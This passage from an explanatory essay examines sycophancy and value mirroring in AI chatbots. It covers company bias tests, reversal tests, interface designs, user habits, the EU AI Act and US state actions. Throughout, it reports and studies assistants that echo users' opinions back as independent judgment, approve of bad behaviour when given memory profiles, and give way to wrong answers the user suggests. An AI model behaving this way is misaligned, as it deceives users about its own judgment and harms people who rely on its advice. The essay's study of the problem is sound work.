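Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test, from October, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded each answer for five faults, including stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and escalating the slant in the user's wording, which is close to value mirroring. OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers. The second figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

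Anthropic's November test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an argument for one party's health policy and then for the other's. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent.

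A model could do very well on Anthropic's test and still mirror its users. An assistant would treat both sides equally if it gave supporters of compulsory voting an excellent case for it and opponents an excellent case against it. That is the right result if each user asked for such a case, but if each asked what the assistant thought, it is the mirroring that a reversal test is meant to detect. In Timoneda's later reversal test, GPT-5.5's position on abortion still depended on the user.

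Companies also designed these tests and used their own models as graders. *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis* (2026) quotes Briana Veccione of the research institute Data & Society, who describes AI labs as "grading their own homework". Veccione wants independent audits, but says outside researchers have no clear way to examine chatbots in enough depth, so their audits are "advisory at best".

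### Changes to memory and the interface

A developer could stop an assistant from using its memory of a user when a question is politically contested. Jain and colleagues' results give this some support, because adding a memory profile made three of their five models much more likely to approve of bad behaviour. But the restriction would disadvantage people whose history is relevant. Someone deciding whether to move abroad, for example, shouldn't have to explain again that their father is ill. A narrower rule would let memory affect which considerations an assistant raises but not the position it takes. This resembles OpenAI's distinction between style and objectivity.

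An assistant could also show which inferences about the user shaped its answer. It might write, "I assumed you put family before career, because of what you told me in March." The user could then correct a mistake, and would know that the advice started from their own priorities. But users can trust an explanation more than they should, as did the man in Yun and colleagues' study who began to doubt his own rating of national security.

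A more direct design would show users the answer that someone with the opposite view would get. The woman who writes about duty and asks whether to look after her father would see her answer beside the one for a woman who writes about independence. This would build a reversal test into the product and give her information she can't get from a single conversation. It would be hard to decide who her opposite is, and the assistant might invent a caricature, which would make its answer to her look better by comparison.

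Experiments on people have tested simpler designs than these. A general warning about sycophancy slightly lowered trust without making it better placed, since it didn't reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right. Describing an AI's values reduced people's reliance on its writing suggestions. Balanced political answers have done best, since people approved of them almost as much as answers that took their side. None of these experiments measured whether people became better at telling agreement tailored to them from agreement the AI would give anyone, which the two-answer design would need to achieve.

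### What users can do for themselves

Leaving one's own opinion out of a question is the measure with the clearest support. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers ended each problem with a wrong answer, introduced with words such as "In my opinion the right answer is". The models' average performance fell by 7, 11 or 34 percent, depending on how the researchers presented the suggestion. Some of the strongest models were highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a model-written justification. Pasting one chatbot's reasoning into another to get a second opinion may carry the same risk.

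A memory profile can reveal an opinion that the user left out of a prompt. ChatGPT's temporary chat can exclude saved memories and custom instructions. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes how the presenter Mikah Sargent used it to tell the model one invented argument from both sides. Even in a temporary chat, the wording of a question can suggest what the user thinks.

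Asking about a quarrel in the third person should help, because the assistant then has less information about which side the user is on. A user could write "two sisters disagree about a wedding" instead of "my sister is angry with me". But telling the story from one sister's side will still bias the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changes in narration altered verdicts mostly in ambiguous cases, which are also the cases where people most want advice.

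Asking a chatbot for the strongest opposing case may help, but the evidence is indirect. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up with closer views when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. They didn't assign that share at random, so the arguments may not have been the cause. Deliberately contrary examples had no clear benefit in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. Because a model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, the result is better treated as material to think about than as the assistant's own judgment.

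These habits mainly protect people who already suspect a problem, because someone who takes agreement as a sign that they are right has no reason to hide their opinion.

### Could the law treat mirroring as manipulation?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, and has applied since February 2025. The ban has four conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
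- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that unintended mirroring could meet the second condition. The first condition is harder to meet, because a technique that emerged from training without anyone choosing it may not count as purposeful. According to a recital to the Act, a provider need not intend the harm, but not intending the harm is different from not intending the technique.

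The third condition may be the greatest obstacle, because mirroring usually supports what a person was already inclined to do. If an assistant agrees with someone who wants to replace their heart medication with a supplement, a regulator would have to show that the person would have kept taking the medication without that agreement. A company that told its assistant to build rapport and then sell a harmful investment would be much easier to prosecute. Most mirroring causes no significant harm in any single case, so Article 5 seems likely to reach only the worst examples.

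American states have addressed sycophancy more explicitly. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states and territories wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safeguards, including independent audits by auditors who could publish their findings without the companies' approval. The letter was not binding. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is binding. It mainly requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it doesn't ban chatbots from agreeing with users.

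### Who should decide how agreeable an assistant is?

If users prefer the system that agrees with them, a company that makes its assistant more honest could lose them to a competitor. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the approving model than the disapproving one. But those two models differed greatly, and a company is more likely to choose between its present assistant and a slightly different one.

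In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. They were also, if anything, less willing to use it again, in a choice that could affect a later decision (p < 0.10). The researchers then sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones. The market therefore doesn't seem to be making chatbots more sycophantic. It may not be making them less sycophantic either, because Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models could already be close to the amount of validation that users like best.

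Leaving mirroring to users' preferences would therefore probably keep it at roughly its present level. That would be fair if users knew what they were choosing, but they see only their own conversations. A person can reasonably choose a warm tone or ask for advice that starts from their religion, but can't make an informed choice to have their opinions repeated back as independent judgment. That kind of mirroring works only if the person doesn't know it is happening. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people, such as a sister or mother whose side of a dispute the assistant never heard.

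Companies currently settle these questions themselves. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, the company collects public comments, and a group from across the company approves the final updates. OpenAI argues that a public document at least lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. It also argues that greater intelligence can't settle value questions, so people need a written rule they can debate.

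Stray and colleagues' work suggests one way to give the public a larger role, which is to judge an AI's political answers by how much people on both sides approve of them. This suits divisive questions, where no company has an obvious right to choose the answer, but it works less well for factual questions because both sides can approve of something false.

A reasonable rule would let users set the tone and personal priorities, and have an assistant take their side on anything else only when they explicitly ask. Independent auditors could then run reversal tests on consumer products and publish the results. Companies would have to let outsiders check whether the assistant tells everyone the same thing, but no regulator would need to decide what the assistant should say about abortion or voting.
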